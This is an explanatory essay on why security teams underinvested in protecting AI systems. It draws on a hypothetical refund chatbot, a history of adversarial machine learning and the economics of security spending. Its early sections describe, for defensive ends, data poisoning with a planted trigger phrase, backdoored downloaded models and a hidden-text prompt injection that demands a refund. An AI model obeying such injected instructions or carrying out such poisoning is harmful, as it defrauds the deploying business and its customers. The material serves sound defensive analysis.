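# Why cybersecurity teams have been slow to secure AI systems

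## What securing an AI system involves and whose job it is

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the software around them from attack or misuse. It is a small branch of cybersecurity, which protects an organisation's computers, accounts and data from unauthorised access. Most people in cybersecurity spend their days on traditional threats that don't depend on AI, such as phishing (messages that trick staff into giving up passwords or money), malware, ransomware, stolen credentials and unpatched software. Meanwhile, companies began using machine learning for spam filters, fraud checks and recommendations, and later language models for customer service and office work. For most of that time, their security teams devoted few staff and little money to protecting those systems from attack. Some observers blame executives for underfunding security in general. Others say that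 traditional threats deserved to come first, or that nobody had the skills to secure AI or knew whose job it was.

### A chatbot that can issue refunds

Suppose a mid-sized retailer runs a chatbot that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds when complaints seem fair. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The retailer downloaded a free model, trained it further on several years of its own customer correspondence, and then connected it to the order database and the payment system. These connections made the chatbot an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

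An attacker may not need to know anything about AI. The chatbot runs on rented servers, uses code libraries that strangers maintain, and is protected by administrators' passwords. A thief with the right password can issue refunds without touching the model. AI is software and inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their subject is narrower. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or decides, and of defences against them.

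The model itself is a set of very large files that an intruder can copy. A slower form of theft is model extraction, in which an attacker sends carefully chosen queries and works out the model's properties from the answers. Researchers have used it on commercial language models to recover internal dimensions and, up to some mathematical symmetries, a single layer, which is far from the whole model. Companies can limit queries or watch for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both measures. Theft is perhaps a smaller threat to our retailer than what it downloaded. In model poisoning, someone publishes a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. Researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by the user, including training meant to make the model safer.

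Data poisoning achieves a similar result through the training data. A fraudster could send the retailer dozens of genuine complaints over a year, each containing the same odd phrase and ending in a legitimate refund, and wait for the model to learn to link the phrase with refunds in the next round of training. The public data used to train the original model is also exposed. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace its content. The attack can work even if the attacker tampers with a relatively small portion of the data.

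In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a customer emailing a refund address might write, in white letters on a white background, that a supervisor has approved a £400 refund and that the assistant should pay it at once. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party plants the text in a document or web page that the model reads later. The refund email is near the border between the two. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

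The attack works because the model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers solved that by sending the user's text in a separate slot that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no such slot because they only predict the next piece of text, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Training and filters make an attack harder, but a filter for known phrases does little because there are endless ways to reword them.

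The damage from a successful injection depends on the tools the chatbot can use. If it can only draft replies, the attacker can make it write an embarrassing letter. If it can pay any sum to any card, the attacker in effect controls the payment system. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between two software developers: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person would. For the retailer, this means ordinary code outside the model that checks the order exists, pays only to the original card and limits refunds to, say, £40 each and twenty a day. The retailer could then lose at most £800 a day to injected refund requests.

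If the retailer adds a model that judges photographs of damaged goods, evasion attacks also matter. In these attacks, someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

A conventional security team already covers a good deal of this, though unevenly.

| Part of the chatbot | What conventional security covers | What it usually leaves out |
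|---|---|---|
| Servers, accounts, code libraries | Patching, login checks, network monitoring | Little that is peculiar to AI |
| Model files | Who can open or copy them | Extraction through queries; backdoors in a downloaded model |
| Training data | Who can edit the records | What a genuine-looking record will teach the model |
| Text the model reads | Malware and malicious links | Instructions in plain language |
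| Tools the model can call | Permissions for staff and ordinary programs | Permissions that change with whose text the model is reading |

In the fourth row, the starkest case, an email that asks for a refund in polite English has no attachment or bad link, so a mail scanner finds nothing in it. Experience doesn't necessarily help either. David C has met many security professionals with web application backgrounds who assume that prompt injection is the same problem as SQL injection and would therefore expect a clean fix.

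People disagree about how different all this makes the work. CompTIA's *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Falls Short for AI Systems* (2026) argues that companies should treat AI as a distinct category of risk and that existing controls often fail on it. CompTIA sells training and certificates in this subject. The practitioners whom NIST consulted leaned the other way. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* records their advice to build on existing practice while identifying what is new. Their advice looks closer to right for the refund chatbot, because its most useful protection, the cap on refunds, is a very old kind of control. But somebody has to know that the chatbot needs a cap, and an inventory of servers and laptops won't show that.

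### Three things that surveys call "AI security"

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It separates three activities under the keywords Secure, Thwart and Defend. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew much the same division in an earlier essay.

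- **Securing AI systems** is the chatbot problem: protecting the company's own models, data and connected tools.
- **Defending against attackers who use AI** covers, for example, a criminal who has a language model write convincing phishing emails to the retailer's accounts department. The retailer may own no AI at all and still face this.
- **AI for defence** means using AI tools to do ordinary security work. A team that receives thousands of automated alerts a day might use a model to pick out the few that matter.

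Only the first of these is AI security in the strict sense, though the three overlap in practice. For example, an alert-sorting model reads text that attackers can influence, so it needs securing like any other AI system. Barbara Cuthill, who helped write the draft, said when NIST released it that every organisation will have to deal with all three. They still require different skills and involve different purchases.

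Surveys often fail to distinguish securing AI systems from using AI for defense or defending against attacks that use AI. In a hypothetical example, a polling firm asks 100 security chiefs, "Is AI security one of your top three spending priorities this year?" and 60 say yes. The firm then asks those 60 what most of the money will buy. Thirty-five name AI tools that sort alerts, 17 name protection against AI-written phishing, and eight name the testing or protection of their company's own AI systems. The firm would report that 60% of companies made AI security a top priority, although only 8% meant securing AI systems. A bigger sample wouldn't fix this, because the question is ambiguous. The same ambiguity can also make attacks on AI systems look more common than they are, because people asked about "AI security incidents" will include AI-written phishing.

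On 29 September 2026 President Trump introduced a further label by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST's project page is accordingly titled *Cyber SI Profile*, but the three activities on it are unchanged.

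### Who decides what gets protected

The chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for an organisation's security. At the retailer, she runs a team that watches for intrusions, manages who can log in to what, chases other departments to install updates and responds when something goes wrong. The board of directors above her decides how much risk the company will accept and approves large spending. Directors may hear from her only a few times a year, and few of them are likely to be security specialists.

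Her budget is usually annual, and salaries, software licences and contracts take up much of it before anyone discusses a new project. If she wants specialists to attack the chatbot and report what they find, she can ask for new budget, meaning money on top of last year's, or move money from something else. The difference matters when a company announces that it is "investing in AI security", because moving money leaves less for other work.

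To choose between projects, she keeps a ranked list of risks, often called a risk register. In a simple version, each entry has a probability, a cost, a named owner and a decision to reduce, insure against, avoid or accept the risk. Suppose she puts the chance of ransomware shutting the warehouse this year at 5% and the cost at £4 million, an expected loss of £200,000. She puts the chance of a serious fraud through the chatbot at 20% and the cost at £50,000, an expected loss of £10,000. On those numbers, the chatbot ranks far below ransomware. But her chatbot estimate is closer to a guess, whereas she can base the ransomware estimate on years of incidents at other companies.

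Some work is exempt from this ranking because a law, a contract or an auditor requires it. A retailer that takes card payments must meet the card industry's security standard whether or not its CISO thinks that is the best use of the money. NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, and ignoring it brings no penalty in itself. It does cover how companies organise the work. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft, lists risk strategy, roles and authorities, policy, oversight and suppliers among the draft's topics. The draft also assigns priorities to its recommendations. CISOs had told NIST that they were already fully occupied with current operations and would benefit from some prioritisation.

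The people who build the chatbot generally work outside the security team. At the retailer they are data scientists and engineers who report to the head of product, and their managers judge them on how many emails the chatbot resolves, how accurate it is and how soon it launches. A security analyst may see a data scientist's 0.1% error rate as a flaw that one person can exploit a thousand times. Vassilev and colleagues explain that making a model harder to fool can also make it less accurate. Meeting a request from the security team may therefore hurt the builders on a measure their managers use to judge them. NIST found little overlap between the two professions' training, differences in their vocabulary, and a tension between the push to adopt AI quickly and unclear ownership of the risk.

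Outside suppliers make it even harder to assign responsibility. If the retailer had rented its model from an AI company instead of downloading one, that company would have to protect the model files and most of the training data, but the retailer would still be responsible for the refund tool and the incoming emails.

### Why "neglect" is a contested word

Three retailers might each spend nothing from their security budgets on a refund chatbot, for different reasons. At the first, the customer service department bought the chatbot and the CISO has never heard of it. At the second, the CISO reviewed the design, had the engineers cap refunds, calculated a worst-case loss of £800 a day and accepted that risk in writing. At the third, the CISO accepted the risk because a salesman told her that his filter stops prompt injection. Only the first case is a plain oversight. The second looks like competent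 management, and the third is a decision based on a mistake. Critics who call low spending neglect tend to have the first case in mind, while CISOs who object to that word tend to be thinking of the second.

No technical standard sets the right level of spending. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate because it depends too heavily on the context and the use. David C tells security teams and "those owning the risk" that no product will entirely remove the risk of prompt injection, and that a company that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task. A CISO who doesn't buy a security product may have correctly concluded that none of those available would solve her problem.

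Budgets can't show which of these happened. The risk register might, if it has an entry for the chatbot with a name and a reason, and so might the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, but outsiders rarely see either. They may also miss some of the spending, because an engineer who takes two weeks to write and test the refund cap is doing AI security while her salary comes out of the product team's budget.

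## How AI security stayed outside ordinary security work

Email providers were among the first companies to use machine learning against people trying to fool it. In the early 2000s, many spam filters learned from examples of good and bad mail, and spammers responded by writing "vi@gra" and padding their messages with innocent words. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, traces the research field to work on these filters in 2004. That year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume that whatever produces the data doesn't react to the method. Spammers do react, so a filter's accuracy can fall quickly after launch.

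### Spam filters

A simple learned spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail. It adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is over a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the spam words and get past the filter by adding enough ordinary words, even if each one lowers the total only slightly.

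In 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, measured how well spammers could evade two filters by adding words to their messages. Both filters had been trained with 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spammers had used them so often that they now looked like spam. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked well. With the best word list for each filter, getting half of the blocked spam through took 112 added words for one filter and 149 for the other. A spammer who could send test messages and see which arrived needed only about 30. Frequent retraining made the attack less effective.

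The security trade was not very alarmed. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, an article for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that companies selling learned filters said poisoning attacks failed, while companies selling other kinds said they worked. He worked on a learned filter himself. In his own experiment, he needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered, and he concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He still wanted more research, and later experiments showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make one popular filter unusable.

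Email companies kept fighting spammers. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began hiding text inside images in 2005, filter makers learned to read the images, and spammers then blurred them with random noise. This was AI security in the strict sense, and some security companies did it routinely. But their customers bought filters with the countermeasures built in, and a failure usually meant more junk mail. A typical company's security team therefore probably had little reason to learn how the attacks or countermeasures worked.

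### Adversarial examples and Tay

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a similar weakness in neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network assign a label they had chosen. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, changes too slight to notice made the network label every image an ostrich. Many of the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, also fooled networks trained on different data, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

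The team, from Google, Facebook and two universities, was interested in how networks learn. The practical use they tested for altered images was to improve training. Mixing the images into the training data of a small network that read handwritten digits cut its error rate from about 1.6% to below 1.2%. A security team would have asked who might want to fool such a network and what they would gain.

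The subject then grew quickly, mostly among machine-learning researchers. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years and complained that newcomers were rediscovering what the spam researchers already knew. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined deployed systems with millions of users and argued that published defences had not substantially improved security in practice. Researchers usually tested a model on its own, against an attacker who could make only tiny changes to pixels. Real attackers often can't alter individual pixels, and they have no reason to keep their changes tiny.

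Evtimov and colleagues attacked systems whose weakness often lay in the ordinary program code that combined the answers of several models. Their attacks seldom worked the first time, even with full knowledge of the system, so they suggested that a system stop answering someone who sends several bad inputs, as a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. A security engineer could have suggested that without knowing much about neural networks. A CISO who ignored the image research in 2018 may have missed less than the amount of it suggested, but she would also have missed the warning that someone can fool a model on purpose.

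The best-known early attack on a deployed AI system came from the public. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned partly from what they told it. Users deliberately taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. By 25 March the company had apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The apology came from Peter Lee, the head of research, whose division had built Tay with the Bing search team. A Microsoft team later classed the episode as data poisoning. At the time, it was easy to see Tay as an embarrassing product launch, which a security department would not normally handle.

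### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

Four years after Tay, Microsoft researchers and engineers interviewed staff at 28 other organisations about how they protected machine learning (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, 2020). At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

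Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. None were startups, and most were in the United States or Europe. Ten were cybersecurity firms, five were in healthcare and four were in government. The rest were in fields such as banking, farming and translation. All had fairly mature machine-learning projects. Sixteen built models with standard toolkits, ten used machine learning as a service and two built their systems from scratch. Kumar and colleagues don't say how they chose the organisations. Microsoft sells machine-learning services and security products, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

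All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst said that his organisation's main threats were malware and spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person), and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" by comparison.

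In their introduction, Kumar and colleagues report that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. Their findings put the count at 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily. The higher count seems to treat those three as lacking tools. The table beside the second count covers a slightly different question, whether the organisation secures its machine-learning systems today, to which three answered yes and 22 no. The safest reading is that three of the 25 organisations with a clear answer believed they were securing their systems adequately.

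The interviewers also went through a list of attacks and asked each organisation to pick the one that would hurt it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model theft | Copies the model | 6 |
| Model inversion | Works back from the model to private training data | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Plants a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | 4 |
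| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on software dependencies and the machine-learning supply chain | Various | 0 |

These choices total 29, as does the paper's breakdown by sector, so a difference of one or two means little. Still, only two of the choices were for adversarial examples, the attack researchers had studied most since 2013. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame helped make poisoning the top choice. One financial technology company, which used machine learning to suggest products to customers, said it worried about an attack like the one on Tay. A bank wanted to protect the client and employee data in its models but had no plan to do so.

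No organisation chose software dependencies or the supply chain, though some may still have worried about them, since each had only one vote. The result is consistent with a belief the interviewers heard from many security analysts. They thought that models built with toolkits such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras were already safe from adversarial attack, because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released the libraries and would have tested them.

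The belief was reasonable for ordinary software. When thousands of companies use the same encryption library, people look hard for its bugs, and everyone who installs the update gets the fix. A machine-learning toolkit is different because its code can be free of bugs and still train a model that someone can fool. The Hotmail filters added up their weights correctly, but they failed because of the words they had learned from their training data to treat as signs of legitimate mail. No amount of testing at Google would have found the problem. Organisations that rented their models made a similar assumption, and one told the interviewers that it expected its provider to supply robust algorithms.

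Even an organisation that wanted to hire would have found few established tools for the new staff to use. Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with the steps in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the company's required process for building secure software, and listed 12 gaps. For ordinary software, a security analyst could look up known attacks in a catalogue, check a flaw's severity score, search the system's logs and install a patch. For machine learning, most of these resources were missing or experimental. Defences were also weak. In 2019 the researcher Nicholas Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it mathematical foundations. One machine-learning engineer wanted to know the worst that could happen if someone fooled his system, but security staff generally couldn't answer that question.

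It is therefore hard to say how much of the low staffing in 2020 was due to neglect. Some organisations may have chosen not to staff a job that nobody yet knew how to do. Others had clearly assumed that a supplier was doing it. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and their list of attacks did not include prompt injection. Later interview studies are a better guide to current skills and staffing.

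### What the National Security Commission said about spending

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, made these concerns an official finding. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its final report, called the protection of AI systems "an afterthought", with rare exceptions, and described investment in research as inadequate. A footnote added that less than 1% of AI research and development funding went to securing AI systems.

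That number came from a remark by Jason Matheny, then the head of CSET and a member of the Commission, on a conference panel on 4 September 2019. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reported it. He also said that engineers had built many AI techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind" and warned of having to spend billions of dollars later to add security. The article gives no method for the estimate, and an essay by one of his CSET colleagues put the share at around 1% rather than below it. Matheny was better placed than most to guess, because he had run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. But the figure was still a guess, and it covered only research money, not what organizations such as banks spent on protecting their own models.

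The Commission also said that only three of 28 organisations had the right tools, a figure from the Microsoft interviews that counts the three unclear answers as a no. To support its claim that attacks were already affecting commercial systems, it cited a Microsoft blog post that Kumar had co-written. Its case that AI systems were poorly protected therefore relied on one commissioner's estimate and the work of one group at Microsoft. I think the finding is plausible, but it did not come from an independent count of what companies were spending.

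The Commission asked government agencies to adopt a framework for describing attacks on AI and to set up red teams, groups of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In another chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, it called for more federal research on AI security and asked NIST to publish and update standards, measurements and tools.

### Catalogues, lists and guidelines

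By then security specialists had begun to fill the first gap on Microsoft's list, the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, already maintained ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security teams use to describe intrusions and plan defences. Kumar and colleagues had asked for it to include attacks on machine learning. In October 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published a separate catalogue in much the same format, which MITRE renamed ATLAS the following year. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence soon cited the new catalogue's case studies of evasion, poisoning and copied models.

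ATLAS filled most of the gap in the catalogues 16 years after the first papers on fooling spam filters, but it did less to help teams detect attacks. When analysts learn to spot an ordinary attack, they can share a detection rule in a common format called Sigma, and other teams can run it on their own logs. ATLAS describes data poisoning, but the retailer from the previous section can't use that description to identify which of its customers' complaints are fraudulent.

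OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, published a similar list for language models in August 2023. Prompt injection came first, and the list also included the supply chain, which no organisation had chosen in 2020. Another entry was "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs, such as a refund chatbot with no limit on refunds.

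The OWASP list gave developers much of the secure coding guidance that the Microsoft team had found missing, at least for language models. The team had also wanted side-by-side examples of safe and unsafe code. Developers have these for SQL injection but, for the reason David C gave, not for prompt injection. The list can mostly help them make a prompt injection attack harder and limit the damage.

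In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidelines for secure AI system development, backed by agencies in more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They recommend that developers work out who might attack a system, test it before release, record what goes into it and prepare for incidents. They also recommend that providers of AI components take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, something many customers in 2020 had assumed providers already did.

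The voluntary guidelines addressed several gaps in deployment and incident response, though mostly by listing what organisations should have. A company that follows them will write an incident plan, but it still has to work out how to respond when a model starts approving fraudulent refunds.

NIST's recent work brought AI closer to security departments' routine work. The 2025 catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues gave researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays", versions of its standard security controls adapted to uses of AI such as agents. It released a draft Cyber AI Profile that December and continued working on it in 2026.

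The draft profile addresses who accepts a risk and who pays to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues, who wrote for developers and the people who respond to attacks, did not include this among their 12 gaps. A CISO can use the profile to include AI in her ordinary planning, but she still lacks a dependable measure of how well a model resists attack. Evtimov and colleagues explain that researchers had often used the share of slightly altered test images that a model still classified correctly, but defences with high scores kept failing against attackers who knew how those defences worked.

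Most of the remaining items on the 2020 list concern what happens after an attack. An ordinary software flaw gets an identification number and a severity score out of ten, so companies that use the software can check whether they are affected. That works for a bug in a machine-learning library. If a customer talks the retailer's chatbot into an improper refund, it is less clear whether the flaw is in the model, the instructions or the retailer's payment code, and therefore who should register it.

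After an attack, investigators may need the training data and past queries as well as the model file, and the company may not have kept them. Repairing the model is harder still. Microsoft could switch off its chatbot Tay, but a manufacturer can't easily do that with a model inside thousands of devices. Kumar and colleagues also saw no clear way to check that a repaired model would work as well as before and no longer have the same weakness. A retailer that finds a poisoned phrase in the old complaints used to train its chatbot can delete the affected complaints and retrain it, but has no standard test to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

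## The view that leaders have always underfunded security

One common explanation for the neglect of AI systems is that executives have always underfunded security. On this view, shared mainframes, office networks and websites all went into service before anyone set aside enough money to secure them, and AI is the latest example. The Microsoft interviews of 2020 fit this pattern, because most of the organisations that called AI security important were not ready to staff it.

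The view holds both that organisations spend too little on security and that their leaders' attitudes are the reason. The first claim can be true without the second, because directors who take security seriously may still have good commercial reasons to underspend.

### Warnings from 1970 to 2002

In the late 1960s, US government offices were buying computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals. Until then, an operator could protect a secret file on a computer by controlling who handled it, much as a clerk protected a paper one. The Defense Department's security rules prohibited running shared systems, even as government offices bought more of them.

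A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation examined the problem. In its report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force asked the department to relax the prohibition so that engineers could gain experience with shared systems. It also wanted the designers of future computers to install security controls "before the fact and as an integral part of the system". It predicted that the computer industry would "eventually have to" supply suitable safeguards. The covering memorandum recommended more research, but it was mainly about timing and did not accuse anyone of underfunding security.

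Ware came closer to criticizing motives in a separate paper on collections of personal records, *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970). He warned that an operator running such a collection for profit might neither know nor care what a client did with the data. He wanted safeguards in place before data banks spread, and thought government might have to require them.

Two years later, the complaint was explicitly about money. The US Air Force had hired a consultant, James P. Anderson, and a panel of specialists to plan research on shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found "virtually nothing now being done" that would help the Air Force with secure computing. An earlier study had recommended a development programme, but it was "not yet funded", and other work was "sporadic and uncoordinated". The panel added that Ware's report had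 not had its intended impact.

The panel also traced the computers' weakness to their designers, who had assumed that any violation of the rules would be accidental and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for commercial customers. The controls therefore contained mistakes and did little against an enemy. "Tiger teams", which tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded in every attempt that the panel knew of. The panel thought engineers had little chance of securing such a system by adding protection later. Jason Matheny made much the same complaint about AI in 2019.

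James Anderson's panel argued that weak security was already costing the Air Force money, because it bought separate computers for separate applications, restricted remote terminals, and cleared everyone who used a system to see the most secret information on it. The panel estimated that its research plan might cut the cost of running computers that held classified data by 20 to 40 percent. This was an unusually direct business case for security, though the panel was also asking for money to do the research.

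By 1991 the warnings had spread beyond the military. That year the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, predicted in *Computers at Risk* that disruptions would increase "without more responsible design and use" of computers and would harm society as a whole. The Council also reported the Defense Department's concern that the market for security was not working.

Eleven years later the Council reviewed its earlier work in *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (National Research Council, 2002), which reprinted passages from the 1991 report and two others. The argument about money is in the subtitle, *Pay Now or Pay Later*. Herb Lin, the senior scientist on the board responsible, wrote in an email announcing it that the oldest of the reports was ten years old, yet "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced" (forwarded in McCullagh, 2002).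 He also said that agencies and businesses needed to recognise the "sorry state of information security", according to Government Executive's *Agencies need to focus on cybersecurity now--or else* (2002). *Ware to Start?*, a 2001 paper, had proposed beginning university courses with the 1970 report because the problems it identified were still current.

These documents are good evidence that security was repeatedly added late, but weaker evidence that leaders everywhere were unwilling to pay for it. A small circle of specialists wrote several of them. James Anderson, Edward Glaser and Daniel Edwards sat on panels for both the 1970 and 1972 reports, and the 2002 report consisted largely of quotations from the Council's own earlier work. All the authors were specialists, and specialists tend to think their field deserves more money. The first two reports also dealt with military computers,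 and military budgets work very differently from a retailer's.

### Why a sensible company might spend too little

The more persuasive argument is that several ordinary features of business encourage even careful, well-informed leaders to underspend on security.

Successful security is hard to see. The CISO of the retailer with the refund chatbot puts the chance of a ransomware attack at 5% a year. If a new project would cut that to 2%, funding it would raise the retailer's chance of getting through the next five years without an attack from about 77% to about 90%. The board will therefore most likely see five years without an attack whether or not it funds the project, and it can't tell from those years whether it decided well. Directors who refused the money will feel vindicated, while those who approved it may wonder what the spending achieved.

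CISOs have the same difficulty when they judge their own work. One CISO interviewed for *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Ruth, Rivera et al., 2025) asked, "How do you quantify the incidents that you avoided because you had good practices?" The CISO didn't claim to have an answer, and tracked progress on major projects instead. The problem is worse with AI, because even the starting estimate is closer to a guess.

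Security is also harder to fund because companies usually treat it as a cost centre, a department that spends money without bringing any in. The retailer's head of product can ask for £100,000 for a chatbot and promise to save £300,000 in staff time. The CISO who asks for £30,000 to test the chatbot can promise only to make something bad less likely. She may also need the product team's engineers to do some of the work, which takes them off projects that could earn money. One of the CISOs in the study by Ruth and colleagues said that this would be a difficult argument to have.

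A legal requirement can settle arguments over security funding. Some CISOs told interviewers that they start a funding request with the compliance requirement because nobody can question it. At one regulated company, senior leaders paid for compliance and contractual duties first, and the CISO then tried to get more money for other risks. This puts AI security at a disadvantage wherever the guidance is voluntary, as NIST's is.

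When a company saves money on security, others may also bear most of the loss. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist unrelated to the 1972 panel's James Anderson, made this argument famous in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He wrote that insecurity "is at least as much due to perverse incentives", disputing the common idea that better technology would solve the problem.

For example, the retailer's chatbot might leak letters from customers, some of which contain bank details. Suppose £30,000 of work a year would prevent leaks that cost £50,000 a year on average. Customers bear £40,000 of that in stolen money and lost time, and the retailer bears £10,000 in lost business. The work is worth doing overall, but the retailer would be spending £30,000 to save itself £10,000. If a law made it compensate customers for three quarters of their losses, its own share would rise to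 £40,000, and the same directors would approve the work without having learned anything new about security.

Ross Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks couldn't brush complaints aside, so they took more care and suffered less fraud. The *Economics and Security Resource Page*, a guide to research in the field, gives the same explanation for differences between countries. But Anderson also reported that the American banks spent less on security than the European ones and got more for it. Their incentives made them spend well, which makes the size of a budget a doubtful measure of neglect.

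The argument covers only some of the harm an AI system can do. If an attacker tricks the chatbot into paying improper refunds, the retailer loses its own money and has a strong reason to stop it. The retailer has less reason to prevent letters from leaking, or to avoid passing a poisoned model on to other companies, because those harms fall largely on others.

Another problem is that buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. They won't pay extra for security they can't check, so a seller who spends money on it gets nothing back. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) recounts how economists and engineers came to study these questions together, and lists the National Research Council's 1991 remarks on the failing security market among the early signs.

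Companies launch new technology before anyone budgets to protect it. Ross Anderson thought this was often rational. In many software markets, customers want the product that other people already use, so the first company to launch may keep the market for years. A rival that spends six months on security may launch too late to win many customers. The first company can release a flawed product and fix it once people are using it.

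Something similar happens inside companies that only use software. A CISO told Ruth and colleagues about a human-resources application that the security team discovered after it had gone live. It emailed people their passwords in plain text and had no second login check. The company had a process for involving the IT department, but nobody had followed it. Another CISO said that engineers will always go and play with new technology and that "the security folks need to catch up". If the customer service department launches a chatbot in March, the security budget may have been fixed the previous autumn.

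All this makes a strong case that companies will tend to spend less on AI security than would be best for everyone. It doesn't show that they will refuse a CISO who asks for the money, and the best evidence suggests they would approve the request.

### When CISOs ask for money

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang of Southern Methodist University in Texas interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs, about how they chose and paid for security projects. The executives came mainly from large organisations in finance, healthcare, retail and government, and 31 worked in the United States. The interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour and, according to the trade publication My TechDecisions, took place between February and October 2015.

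| What the executives reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Senior management supports their work | 81% |
| That support has been growing | 85% |
| Their security budget has risen | 88% |
| Management has pushed back on a budget request | 40% |

Nobody said that support was falling. One CISO, whose budget had nearly doubled, could not remember asking for money and being refused. Another said that his senior management had "gotten religion about how important security is". When executives pushed back, it was often over staffing rather than money. They agreed with the projects but doubted that the security team had enough people to carry them out. Some managers wanted to move faster than their CISO thought wise.

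This is plain evidence against the idea that leaders always underfund security. Most of the executives credited well-publicised breaches with changing leaders' minds, especially the one at Anthem, an American health insurer, which was in the news during most of the interviews. Five of the 40 felt that senior management did not support them adequately. Their organisations had not had a recent security problem and saw no need to do more than the regulations required. Two interviews in one foreign country reminded the researchers of American ones from ten years earlier. The attitude there was that security would get more attention once somebody they knew had been attacked.

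Leaders in 2015 were generous with security funding partly because a risk they had overlooked had become visible. That helps explain how AI security could go underfunded even at a company that treats its CISO well, because directors may give less attention to the risks of a chatbot than to a breach they have all read about.

IBM, which sells security products and services, paid for the study and found most of the participants. The CISOs it found may well work for companies that already buy a lot of security. Moore and colleagues warn that their findings are exploratory and do not generalise to the whole profession.

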